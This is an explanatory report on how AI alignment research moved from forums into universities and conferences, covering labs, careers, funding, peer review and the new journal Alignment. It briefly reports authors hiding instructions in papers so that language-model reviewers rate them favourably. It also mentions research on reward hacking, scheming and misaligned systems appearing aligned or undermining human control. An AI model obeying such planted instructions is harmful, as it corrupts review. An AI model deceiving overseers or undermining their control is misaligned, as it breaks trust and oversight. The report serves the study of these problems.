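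Krueger did his graduate work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. At Cambridge, he co-wrote two papers, one on goal misgeneralization and one on reward hacking, that formally defined problems forum writers had discussed for years. The goal misgeneralization paper is the clearest example of any of the three professors turning a forum idea into a machine learning paper after graduate school. In a 2024 panel discussion, *Current Issues in AI Safety*, he said he had been at Cambridge for three years and would return to Montreal in September.

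According to CIFAR's page *David Krueger*, his current research focuses on the risks of advanced AI, especially agents and language models. (CIFAR is a Canadian research organisation that funds professorships in AI.) But he is on leave for 2026 and is not taking new students. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about the dangers of AI and organise people in response. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *Evitable*, set the goal of making the midterm elections a "referendum" on whether to continue developing frontier AI.

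The three professors and their old colleagues still work together. In 2023 Casper led a survey of the problems with training AI on human feedback. At least 12 of its 32 authors appear on CHAI's roster as faculty, students, alumni, affiliates or former interns. Hadfield-Menell and Krueger were authors, as were Langosco and Pfau from the goal misgeneralization paper. These ties made it easier for the new labs to share ideas and students, but they also mean that agreement among the labs is weak evidence that an idea is right.

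Shi Feng is a more recent example. He was a postdoctoral researcher at NYU, where Bowman was one of his two supervisors, and is now an assistant professor at George Washington University. Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, is a CHAI affiliate but did not train in any of the groups described here. Her Jinesis AI Lab had seven papers accepted at a 2026 language-processing conference and took three papers and nine members to Fisac's conference in Paris. Part of her work is on safety when several language models interact. Her career suggests that universities now hire people to work on AI safety, but it is weaker evidence that the practice spread from Berkeley.

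### Where CHAI's other students went

CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former PhD students among its alumni. Three are professors: Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Dorsa Sadigh, who works at Stanford on robots that interact with people. Five work at nonprofits, including Gleave at FAR.AI and Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. The other seven went to companies, including two each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

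These numbers are approximate because the page lists an eighth company researcher, Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind, under affiliates instead of alumni, and some of its entries are old. For example, it describes the Alignment Newsletter as a weekly with more than 600 subscribers. Even so, only about one in five of the students on the list became a professor. There is no comparable count for the Cambridge, NYU or Oxford groups.

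Shah joined a company, DeepMind, straight after his PhD. Bowman had already built a group at NYU when he went to Anthropic. Students also joined companies. Sam Toyer, who studied under Russell, went to OpenAI's model safety team, and QuALITY's lead author, Richard Pang, went from NYU to Meta. A graduate who joins a company may do more research than a professor, since professors also teach and apply for grants. But when professors leave, there are fewer places for new doctoral students. One forum commenter complained that academics willing to supervise safety PhDs were "evaporating into industry positions".

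### Krueger's case for a university job

Krueger explained his choice in an early 2021 forum post, *AI x-risk reduction*. He argued mainly that a professor could train more people. He estimated that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone at a company.

Most graduates do not become professors. If one in five did, as at CHAI, the professor's ten graduates would include two professors, who would train 20 people over the next five years. The other eight would train about 24 at the company scientist's rate, for a total of about 44. The three people trained by the company scientist would train nine at that rate. If all ten of the professor's graduates trained people at the professor's rate, they would train 100.

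Krueger also thought professors were better placed than company scientists to argue in public. They have more status and can't easily lose their jobs, and many academics distrust people who work for big technology companies. He doubted that companies would support regulation that threatened their business. His personal reasons were that he didn't much like coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone, and didn't want a boss.

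In the comments, Shah replied that good research can grow a field faster than mentoring does, because it gives other people new problems to work on. He added that students could get much of their mentoring from an ordinary PhD programme. He also expected to do better and faster research in industry, and thought early research mattered more than later research. He found the argument about public advocacy the most persuasive part of Krueger's case.

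Another commenter worried about fields where research needs a lot of computing power. In language processing, for example, a safety-minded professor might do little useful research directly and contribute only by training students who then leave for companies. Krueger suggested working with companies, lobbying for government money and making more use of small experiments. Later moves from NYU to Anthropic and Meta suggest the worry was well founded, though the group's debate experiments show that a university could still do useful work on language models.

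The choice also depends on how soon highly capable AI arrives. Krueger thought a faculty job started in 2021 was clearly the better choice if such AI was at least five to ten years away. He accepted that for someone just starting a PhD, it would need to be more like 10 to 15 years away. In September 2022, a year into the Cambridge job, he argued in an update that people should not plan only for the timeline they think most likely. If highly capable AI came very soon, there might be little anyone could do, so it could make sense to prepare for a later date, when research had a better chance of helping.

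A reader replied that the opposite was more likely. If the field keeps growing, many more people will be working on the problem later, so each person's work counts for more now. The reader guessed that a delay of ten years makes work about ten times less valuable. At that rate, a five-year delay divides its value by about 3.2, so ten researchers who finish training in five years are worth about three working today. Another reader estimated the loss at three to five times per decade, which would make the ten worth between four and six. Training students can still be the better choice on these figures, but the advantage is much smaller than in Krueger's original estimate, and if AI arrives before the students are ready, they will be too late to help.

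Krueger also wrote in the update that large models were still awkward to use inside companies, and that companies favoured big projects, which he assumed managers directed. A commenter replied that the first claim was mostly false at DeepMind. The commenter said projects there were larger than in universities, but managers mostly did not direct them.

Transformer reported that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules on publishing research from about 2022, as they turned that research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for unflattering implications. He said these reviews affected which projects people were willing to start. This supports Krueger's argument for universities, though the account of OpenAI's reviews comes from one anonymous source.

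### Letting students lead

Krueger told an interviewer that "agenda" was too grandiose a word for what he had. When he set up the Cambridge group, he looked for talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the problem and would be good colleagues, then put them together to "just see what happens". He had seven PhD students at the time of the interview. He left Cambridge after three years, so his estimate of ten researchers in five years was never fully tested there.

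In the work on goal misgeneralization, for example, Langosco and his teammates brought their own experiments and an idea from the forum, and Krueger helped turn them into a conference paper.

The method depends on finding students who already have good ideas. Krueger could recruit people who had learned about alignment through CHAI internships, AI Safety Camp or the forum. A professor whose applicants had only taken ordinary machine learning courses might have to assign more topics. Krueger was pessimistic about solving alignment by technical means. He thought people would need to coordinate to avoid some kinds of AI development altogether, and that this required support from academics and the wider public. That helps explain why he later put his time into Evitable.

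### Jobs and grants

Graduates can pass on these habits as professors only if they get faculty jobs. One reader of Krueger's 2021 post objected that a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is much harder to get than a research job at a company. Another replied that the two require similar preparation, so an unsuccessful candidate can usually fall back on a company job. Krueger had been ready to move anywhere in the world for a job at a university in roughly the top 50 to 100.

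Universities and funders have rewarded some of this work. MIT has promoted Hadfield-Menell from assistant to associate professor. Fisac has a US National Science Foundation CAREER award, which supports early-career faculty. In 2025 CIFAR appointed Krueger and Jin to chairs under Canada's national AI strategy, and its description of Krueger's work begins with reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors thought much of their academic audience was not ready for a full discussion of that risk. But these examples cannot show how often hiring committees undervalue alignment research, because rejected candidates are harder to find than successful ones.

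Grants now come from a wider range of sources than when the first groups started. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists about $18 million in donations to CHAI from three donors by June 2022, about 95% of it from Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has since become another important source. It gave Hadfield-Menell an early-career fellowship in 2022 for work on alignment, and its page *David Krueger* lists Krueger in its current programme, Science of Trustworthy AI. Jin has a Discovery grant from the Canadian government. Karim Abdel Sadek, who began a PhD at CHAI in 2025, has a fellowship for research on cooperative AI.

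Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still far larger than most of these sources. Transformer reported that the funder had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on "navigating transformative AI", though this money went to nonprofits and individual researchers as well as universities. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment. Professors in this field therefore still depend heavily on a few donors, and a change in one donor's priorities could affect several labs at once.

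University labs have plenty of applicants but too few supervisors and too little money to pay students. Saphra told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students". Hadfield-Menell asks prospective students to fill in a form because he cannot answer all their emails fairly, and he typically can't meet them before they apply. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI. A safety student at a German university gave another reason to hesitate in *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, arguing that very few academic papers have any effect on the world outside. The student called these opinions "somewhat hot takes", but they are worth considering for anyone who hopes to influence AI companies.

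### Computing power and access to models

Transformer estimated that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars. Gleave said that academic computer science "is not structured to support" work on this scale.

Most safety experiments do not require training a leading model. Each training run in the coin experiments needed only one processor, and the NYU debate studies relied more on human judges than on computing. Other work is difficult because it requires access to a model somebody else trained. A probe like Burns's needs a model's internal activations, which a company may not share with outsiders. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. But access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

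Hadfield-Menell's group studies the problem of access to models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which Krueger co-wrote, argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. In 2025 the group published *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, about tests that modify a model's internals or weights, and a paper on managing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download. University labs can run experiments on open-weight models that would be impossible through a company's chat service. But the results may not apply to the most capable models, because the companies may have trained those differently.

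More money can solve part of the computing problem. A grant like the one Steinhardt's lab received for computing in 2025 pays for experiments on existing models, but it would cover only a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. It also doesn't give the lab access to a company's unreleased models.

### The older groups in 2026

CHAI is still active. It planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop in 2026 (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). Its roster lists 20 current PhD students, compared with roughly 25 in April 2022. The number may have fallen, but the roster is not fully up to date, and the two figures may not cover the same people. The five-year period of Open Philanthropy's second grant has ended.

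Students also move from the newer labs back to the older ones. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell advised at MIT, started a PhD at CHAI in 2024. Steinhardt remains on the Berkeley faculty.

Krueger, the professor who started Cambridge's safety lab, has left the university. He is on leave this year, so he is not replacing the lost student places in Montreal. NYU's group has continued without Bowman in residence, but its recent grant from Microsoft is small compared with the grants that established the Berkeley groups.

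Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and some of its researchers moved to Berkeley. Owain Evans now leads a group there that studies situational awareness, deception and truthfulness in language models, and Michael Cohen became a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Oxford still has academics with links to the field, including Jakob Foerster, an associate professor of engineering and CHAI affiliate known for his work on multi-agent reinforcement learning.

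## What academic legitimacy added

Krueger also wanted researchers outside universities to publish. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he described asking independent researchers and people at safety nonprofits why they avoided machine learning conferences. Transformer later listed their three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write conference papers, and they were all too busy and did not want to write them.

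Krueger answered that strangers might have useful expertise, that mainstream interest in safety was growing, and that these groups could learn to write papers or hire someone who knew how. He added that perhaps funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow. He also offered the more cynical explanation that informal work is protected from competition because newcomers have to talk to the people who did it. One reader replied that newcomers only have to follow a link to the forum. Another thought it more likely that researchers exaggerate the burden of publishing because the process is boring and frustrating.

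Academic legitimacy is the standing an idea gains among outsiders from peer review, university positions and citations. Seeking it was worth the effort only if review improved the work, papers reached people who didn't read the forum, and institutions took reviewed work more seriously. Conference publication added little if a preprint would have brought the same benefits, or if academics were about to take up the subject anyway.

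### What reviewers catch

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, supported Krueger in the comments. He thought researchers could easily believe they were making progress on work that a reviewer would quickly see had gaps or repeated something they had never read. He had helped turn two pieces of forum work into papers, one on Goodhart's law and one on MIRI's theoretical research. Both needed a lot of rewriting and expansion, which he thought was clearly worthwhile. But he was describing how they became preprints, so at least part of the improvement came from writing for outsiders rather than from referees.

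*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post, similarly argues that writing a paper forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. One reader suggested a division of labour based on the history of image recognition. The forum would supply alignment's equivalent of ImageNet, the contest that gave researchers a common target, and academics would supply the equivalent of AlexNet, the network that won it in 2012.

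Steven Byrnes, an independent alignment researcher, doubted that academics were better at solving well-defined problems. For example, he thought Chris Olah's collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. The post's author replied that universities had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. These methods estimate how much each input mattered to a prediction, which is a different problem, so they don't refute Byrnes's example.

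Interpretability also provides the best evidence of duplicated work. Transformer reported complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. A reviewer from language processing would be well placed to notice this duplication.

Referees found some of the problems in the papers described in earlier sections and missed others. A NeurIPS reviewer identified real shortcomings in Turner's work on power-seeking, but forum readers caught his misreading of his own theorem. Referees overlooked the missing condition in the 2022 paper on reward hacking, and the fullest criticism of Burns's method came only after ICLR had accepted the paper.

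The wording of Ngo's introduction to alignment also changed between the forum and conference versions. In August 2022 the forum version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* stated that, without substantial action, artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will likely" pursue goals that people would find very undesirable. By March 2024 the preprint stated only that AGIs "could learn" to pursue goals in conflict with human interests. The abstract of the ICLR version, published that year, calls the work a "position paper" about "hypothetical AGI systems".

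The March preprint's abstract contains neither of those last two phrases, so Ngo and his co-authors may have added them to satisfy the conference. There are several possible reasons for the earlier change from "will likely" to "could", including referees' comments, the views of the two co-authors who had joined him, and second thoughts. The new claim is easier to defend but less precise about how likely the danger is.

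A better argument for formal review is that every submission gets reviewed. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a 2026 plan for a new journal, points out that a few forum posts attract deep scrutiny while most never get a thorough expert reading. Turner's post was popular, so it had readers who could check his theorem. An unknown author who posted a long proof might get no comments, whereas a conference would assign the paper several reviewers.

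### Conference reviewing in 2025 and 2026

That advantage disappears if reviewers leave the reading to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned. By late 2025, according to Transformer, ICML had also banned authors from hiding instructions in a paper that tell a language model to review it favourably, a trick they had found for exploiting the practice. The rules show that the organisers considered both problems serious, but don't show how many reviews are affected or how often the decisions are wrong.

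The papers on power-seeking, goal misgeneralization and reward hacking all passed review before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this problem does not affect them, but it makes acceptance a less reliable sign of quality for newer papers.

The new journal *Alignment* is partly a response to these weaknesses. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, wrote in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026) that it is for work that needs more rigorous checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. They mainly had in mind theoretical research, which rarely improves scores on standard tests. The advisory board includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, and Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna, who worked on reward tampering.

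The journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 on reviewing each paper and estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost.

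They also want one reviewer to write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, because publishing only the decision leaves out most of what the reviewers learned. These summaries would resemble the opinions in Shah's newsletter, except that the writer would have refereed the paper.

The founders tried both ideas at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, for about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly and the summaries caused little conflict with authors, but reviewers responded more slowly after the conference. The deadline may explain the early promptness, and the trial had no unpaid group for comparison, so it is weak evidence that payment improves reviews.

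*Alignment* will let authors and reviewers use language models freely, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. It may also give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service. Each report costs $30 to $50 and takes about half an hour. If these reports become good at finding errors, anyone could buy one before posting a preprint, and would have less reason to submit to a conference for error-checking.

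### Who reads a paper

In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), Leon Lang, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, wrote that academics mostly read work that is at least on arXiv. He expected universities' share of safety research to grow, so he thought it was becoming more important to put the forum's main insights into a form that newcomers would read. As weak evidence of this growth, he reported that one faculty member at his university wanted to design a course that included scalable oversight, and that four more were starting to read about existential safety with an open mind.

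One of Krueger's readers had seen this barrier when showing forum articles to people in machine learning. Some of these people assumed there was a reason they had never heard of the author, while others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the articles were right. Another reader, who worked in mainstream machine learning, disliked how academics write to impress reviewers but often found LessWrong research even harder to understand. Krueger has written that some of the forum's unsupported claims lead established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very confident.

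The closest thing to a test was a small pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns in 2022. They showed introductory material on AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical material by machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on existential risk.

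The researchers in the study liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt best, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, both well liked among effective altruists, came last. None of the eight items was a conference paper, so the study could not show whether peer review makes a text more persuasive. It does suggest that academics are willing to read a blog post if the author belongs to their field and writes in its style. One reader pointed out that most of Steinhardt's series is not about AI risk, so researchers may have enjoyed it without becoming more worried about that risk.

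Byrnes reached a different group of academics without publishing in journals. He studies the brain for what it may reveal about AI, and after two years he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent that time writing peer-reviewed papers. He reads their papers closely and contacts them. Sometimes an author tells him he may be the first person to have read the paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and the referees.

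Manheim accepted this but thought Byrnes was unusually proactive. Byrnes also has a PhD, and Manheim thought early-career researchers have trouble being taken seriously without a more visible record. The disagreement is therefore partly about who is publishing, since a paper is more useful to someone who has no credentials and is unlikely to write to dozens of strangers.

The citation analysis in Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) cannot show whether an idea gained readers when someone turned it into a paper, because it leaves out blog posts. The database lists about 930 works on the safety of transformative AI, with citation counts for essentially all those that could have them, but the analysis covers only the 360 or so traditionally formatted works that safety organisations had produced since 2016. Riedel and Deibel excluded blog posts because their collection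 of these was too haphazard.

A direct comparison between posts and papers would also be hard to interpret. Academics may read a post and cite only the paper, which makes the paper look more influential than it was. Researchers tend to turn their most promising ideas into papers, and those ideas might have spread anyway. Riedel and Deibel warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Work on subjects such as self-driving cars can dominate citation rankings because it has a wider audience.

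Papers probably gain much of their readership from preprints. Burns and colleagues posted theirs on 7 December 2022, about five months before the ICLR conference. The 2019 mesa-optimization report circulated as a preprint, and ARC released its latent knowledge report as an online document, yet academic papers built on both. Manheim recommended starting with arXiv, which in his view provides many of the benefits of publishing without the burdens of review, though with less feedback.

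Even a preprint takes more effort than a forum post. One of Krueger's readers believed arXiv's moderators had made it clear that they did not want forum posts. Someone who wrote a guide to submitting them disagreed. According to the guide, if a post already looks like a paper, submitting it can take less than an hour. Otherwise the author may have to rewrite it, and the moderators could still reject it.

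### Universities, funders and governments

Publication clearly matters in universities, because theses and faculty jobs depend on it. It mattered less to the donors who funded most of the groups in this report. They already cared about existential risk, and they gave partly in the hope of buying academic standing.

Government funding is a better test of what academic legitimacy added, since officials had no such commitment. The strongest example is the National Science Foundation's 2023 programme, whose description echoes *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. But that paper circulated as a preprint, so if it did influence the programme, its engineering style and its authors' affiliations are more likely explanations than peer review.

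Peer-reviewed work has also reached governments, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers, uses the CoinRun example. Turning the forum idea into a paper clearly produced an experiment to cite, but the report might have used it without peer review, because the experiment is easy to explain and was public as a preprint for more than a year before ICML.

The founders of *Alignment* believe that peer review matters to the public. They write in their plan that workshop papers are seldom useful for communicating AI risk because public communication "prefers peer-reviewed research". They give no examples, and they have an interest in promoting their journal. Transformer cited a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. That finding is about scientists in general, and it is unclear how many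 people would distinguish a reviewed paper from a preprint by the same professor.

Academic standing can also attract money to the wrong work. One commenter on Lang's post noted that governments had for years funded "AI safety" in another sense, for example at the University of York's safe autonomy laboratory and through DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. The commenter expected most new grants to go to similar near-term problems, such as stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs. Byrnes suspected that a university given money to endow a professorship in AGI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to the press release. He preferred to fund particular projects, such as one led by Steinhardt or Russell.

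### What academics would have done anyway

In 2020 Gavin Leech, a researcher in the effective altruism community, tried to estimate how much academics were already contributing to alignment without setting out to. Work on making systems reliable or easier to understand can help with the safety of advanced AI even if its authors have never considered the subject. He began with an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work that was relevant:

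relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of it that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of research directly on short-term safety, and SL is the part of it that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then applied an 80% discount, so five units of this academic work counted as one unit of deliberate alignment research. He left university safety groups such as CHAI out of the academic total to avoid counting anyone twice.

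As an invented example, take 100,000 academics and let C be 90%, CS 5%, S 2% and SL 10%. The relevant share is

(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0065

which is equivalent to 650 people. After the discount they count as 130, slightly more than the 110 or so researchers in a review of the safety community's work in 2019. Leech likewise concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the community's. He was confident that it was notable but had little confidence in the exact figures.

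The answer depends heavily on how much to discount work done without existential risk in mind. One reader thought the discount might be only 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. In the example, those discounts leave the equivalent of 585 people or 13. Another reader guessed that the safety community did about 70% of all the useful work, which would require a discount of about 93% in the example. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and this reader named two by the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed more important.

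Leech replied that he had counted people because it was easy and that he would welcome any measure of their productivity. He later wrote that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound. That is fair if he meant only that academics contributed something, but his estimate is too uncertain to support a comparison with the safety community's contribution.

Leech's argument both strengthens and weakens the case for publishing. Around 100,000 researchers made a large potential audience, and redirecting even a few hundred of them would have multiplied the size of the field. But if many already worked on related problems, and ordinary incentives were drawing them closer, some would have joined the field without the forum's help. Leech thought academic work might eventually dwarf the safety community's.

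Lang expected the growth to come from the public's new interest in AI, not from alignment papers. ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier. The early papers probably did more to shape what newcomers worked on than to attract them. A student who became worried about AI in 2023 could find both a definition of goal misgeneralization and game environments for studying it, and cite them in a thesis.

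Byrnes used a similar argument against Krueger's advice. He expected good ideas to reach machine learning through researchers in computer science departments, such as Krueger and those at CHAI, who explain alignment to their colleagues all the time. He thought that getting results into a conference would cut the amount of research some other people did by half or more. Byrnes had nothing that would suit a machine learning conference and no plans to publish his alignment work in peer-reviewed venues.

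This is a good reason for Byrnes not to write conference papers, but it depends on somebody else writing them. If university researchers had made the same choice, nobody would have passed the ideas on. Manheim called publication a public good, because most of the benefit goes to other people, and inferred that researchers publish too little. Byrnes answered that academics already gain jobs, grants and status from papers, and often publish too much. Both can be right, since researchers who depend on donors from the safety community have much less to gain from a conference paper than those who need a faculty post.

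In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Byrnes proposed deciding case by case whether a project belongs in a university, a company, a nonprofit or independent research, and the post's author agreed. Krueger's idea of tying grants to publishable work would leave less room for such choices. Manheim more modestly recommended that researchers who have never published a paper do so at least once. Until they try, they can only guess how much effort review would take or what reviewers would find.

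## What academic legitimacy cost

Richard Ngo had already made the effort that Manheim recommends. He rewrote his introduction to alignment for machine learning researchers and published it at ICLR. By February 2026 he thought that he and other alignment researchers should have paid less attention to how machine learning researchers think. Other critics complain that publishing takes too long, steers people toward easy problems, leads them to leave their real motives unstated, or gives results more authority than they deserve.

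Anyone hoping to avoid these drawbacks needs to know whether they come from universities, from peer review, or simply from writing for strangers, which requires familiar terms even in a preprint or blog post.

### Concepts that changed in translation

Ngo set out his argument in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, a forum post dated 24 February 2026. His first premise is that alignment researchers and machine learning researchers had different ontologies, or sets of basic concepts to think with. Alignment researchers talked about inner alignment, corrigibility and situational awareness. In machine learning, an agent's goal was whatever its reward function specified, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain English did not fit. Ngo compares this to a type error in programming, such as supplying a word where the program needs a number.

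Ngo's second premise is that translation was possible but slow and unrewarding. Machine learning researchers raised objections that seemed like nitpicking to alignment researchers. He attributes this partly to real difficulty communicating and partly to motivated reasoning. Even researchers who accepted a concept in principle rarely acted on its implications, which could have upset their career plans.

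Third, he thinks the translators wasted time and sometimes confused themselves. His main example is the name "goal misgeneralization". He considers a MIRI paper that formalized instrumental convergence not very useful but mostly harmless. He also values his own ICLR paper, whose main goal was translation, much less than he once did.

Finally, Ngo argues that the alignment concepts turned out to describe language models better. People now routinely give AI systems instructions, and machine learning researchers discuss situational awareness. He thinks these researchers added such ideas without rethinking the rest, and that most would give a confused answer if asked why a model follows instructions at all. He concludes that early exposure to machine learning harmed ideas that needed time to develop, and calls the push for engagement by Open Philanthropy and others, including himself, "a significant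 mistake".

This conclusion depends mostly on the last premise, for which Ngo gives only two examples. A footnote to the post weakens one of them. He writes there that training models to follow instructions helped close the gap, partly by introducing the idea of a persona, which belongs to neither ontology. If so, keeping alignment ideas away from machine learning would not have produced the missing concept. He also concedes that machine learning researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to use the existing literature.

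Commenters disagreed mainly about present-day research. Ngo thinks safety researchers now rely on vague concepts of their own, such as "scheming", and that outsiders who think about models as personas have better ideas. leogao called the work on personas unfalsifiable "just so stories" and thought ordinary safety work at AI companies did more good. Ngo had also suggested that researchers treat scheming as a simple yes-or-no property. Bronson Schoen replied that they don't, and that experiments can't wait for a finished theory of honesty. But one commenter agreed with Ngo about OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The commenter recalled that it was meant to frame alignment so that machine learning researchers could contribute, and said this had not worked out.

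Keeping a separate vocabulary has drawbacks too. One forum reader who knew deep learning was infuriated to discover, after a lot of digging, that "inner alignment" mostly meant generalization error. Ngo would presumably say that equating the two is a mistake, but a reader who starts there at least knows which papers to read next.

Most of this distortion comes from writing for people who think in other terms, and it would occur in a preprint as well. Universities are not the main source. Shah was at DeepMind when his group named goal misgeneralization, and Ngo was at OpenAI when he wrote his introduction. Peer review may add some pressure, since the ICML group wanted a name that connected with what their reviewers studied.

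### Problems that suit a paper

In the debate under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Simon Skade argued that the need to publish distorts research. He said it leads researchers to choose projects they can do with current systems over longer, less certain ones, and to pick subproblems they can solve quickly while neglecting the core difficulties. Skade thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needs a solution in ten.

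PabloAMC, who wrote the post, found this exaggerated and replied that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail, and that some distortion would be better than being unable to measure much progress. Lukas Gloor objected that a watered-down problem could mislead people into thinking alignment is easier than it is. PabloAMC answered that MIRI also works on simplified problems, such as how to fill the universe with diamond given a computer the size of Jupiter.

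Some of the conversions fit Skade's description. Burns and colleagues gave up ARC's worst-case guarantee, and Bowman and colleagues replaced Cotra's fuzzy tasks with multiple-choice questions. In both cases the easier problem made an experiment possible, so the choice did harm only if researchers then neglected the harder problem. In the comments on Krueger's *Publish or perish*, Steven Byrnes thought the loss would be greatest when the wish to publish changes what a person works on.

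Another forum critic suggested that good answers to perhaps five or ten of the 213 concrete research problems on one list might lead to meaningful progress on the core of alignment, but this is one person's guess. The founders of *Alignment* give broader, though still informal, evidence in *An alignment journal coming soon*, where they write that people commonly report that conferences serve foundational research badly.

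The best reply to the claim that some subjects are impossible to publish on is that authors give up too early. One researcher in a forum discussion had often heard this claim and had rarely found it to be true. Papers on such subjects needed more work to explain the idea and justify the claims. Turner's theorem, for example, appeared at NeurIPS even though it was pure theory about a danger that many academics dismissed.

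Universities probably contribute most to this pressure, because a student needs several finished papers within a few years. Referees add to it by favouring claims they can check. But leaving academia would not remove it. A reader of the forum post *The field of AI alignment* pointed out that funders have trouble deciding whom to support when good work stays hard for others to understand for years. Bowman's simplified experiment also took place at Anthropic, where nobody needed it for a thesis.

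### The wait for publication

Publishing at a conference takes at least about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, said people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may feel they can't be "standing around writing".

The actual waits were usually much longer than three months.

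| Idea | First informal text | Preprint | Conference | Wait after preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | August 2019 | May 2021 | July 2022 | 14 months |
| Power-seeking theorem | Late 2019 | Late 2019 | December 2021 | About 24 months |
| Latent knowledge | December 2021 | December 2022 | May 2023 | 5 months |
| Ngo's introduction to alignment | August 2022 | Within weeks | May 2024 | About 20 months |

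The average wait after the preprint was about 16 months. Burns and colleagues were accepted in a single round, whereas Turner had already submitted a version to NeurIPS without success. According to *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay about the paper by Ngo and his co-authors, the reviewers liked that paper but the chair vetoed it.

In all four cases, people could read the preprint during the wait. *The Alignment Newsletter* covered the CoinRun experiments about a year before ICML published them. The delay also doesn't make a theorem out of date. Hobbhahn's complaint applies better to his own organisation's work, which tests particular models, because a finding about one model's behaviour may matter little once its developer has replaced that model.

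Goal misgeneralization took the longest to reach a preprint, 21 months, mainly because more than a year passed before anyone ran the proposed experiments. Writing accounted for little of the wait. A forum that rewards new ideas can therefore cause delays too, if nobody there has a reason to test them.

The time authors spend on papers is a more serious drawback. Turner spent several hundred hours revising work that he later wished he had dropped much earlier. Manheim argued in the comments on *Publish or perish* that some of this time could be saved, because people write forum posts less clearly than they should, and turning an unclear post into a paper takes far more work than turning a clear one into a paper.

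Another commenter, who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown". He pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, while everyone can read the comments under a post. Peer review causes the wait, but authors have to rewrite their work for any audience that doesn't already know the subject. Those who only post a preprint avoid the wait but still have to do much of the rewriting.

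### Motives left unsaid

Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to view people worried about existential risk with suspicion, as if they were recruiting for a religion. Researchers who expected that reaction had a reason to write about self-driving cars and leave out extinction, as Hendrycks and his co-authors partly did in 2021.

Authors who were more open risked rejection, and the chair rejected Ngo's paper as "too speculative". An essayist who wrote about the paper wanted more speculation. He thought it explained how AI systems might come to have goals of their own, but not why those goals would be broad enough to threaten civilisation. He would have liked a concrete story of how events might lead to disaster, and wrote one himself. He could see why Ngo and his co-authors had not, since a chair who disliked the original was unlikely to welcome such a story. If he is right, caution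 about the motive also weakened the argument, because readers could not examine the missing step.

The abstract that ICLR published for *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* ends with the warning that misaligned systems may appear aligned. The abstract of a preprint revised in 2025 adds that such systems might irreversibly undermine human control over the world. The authors may have only needed to save space at ICLR, but they cut the sentence that best explains why the subject matters.

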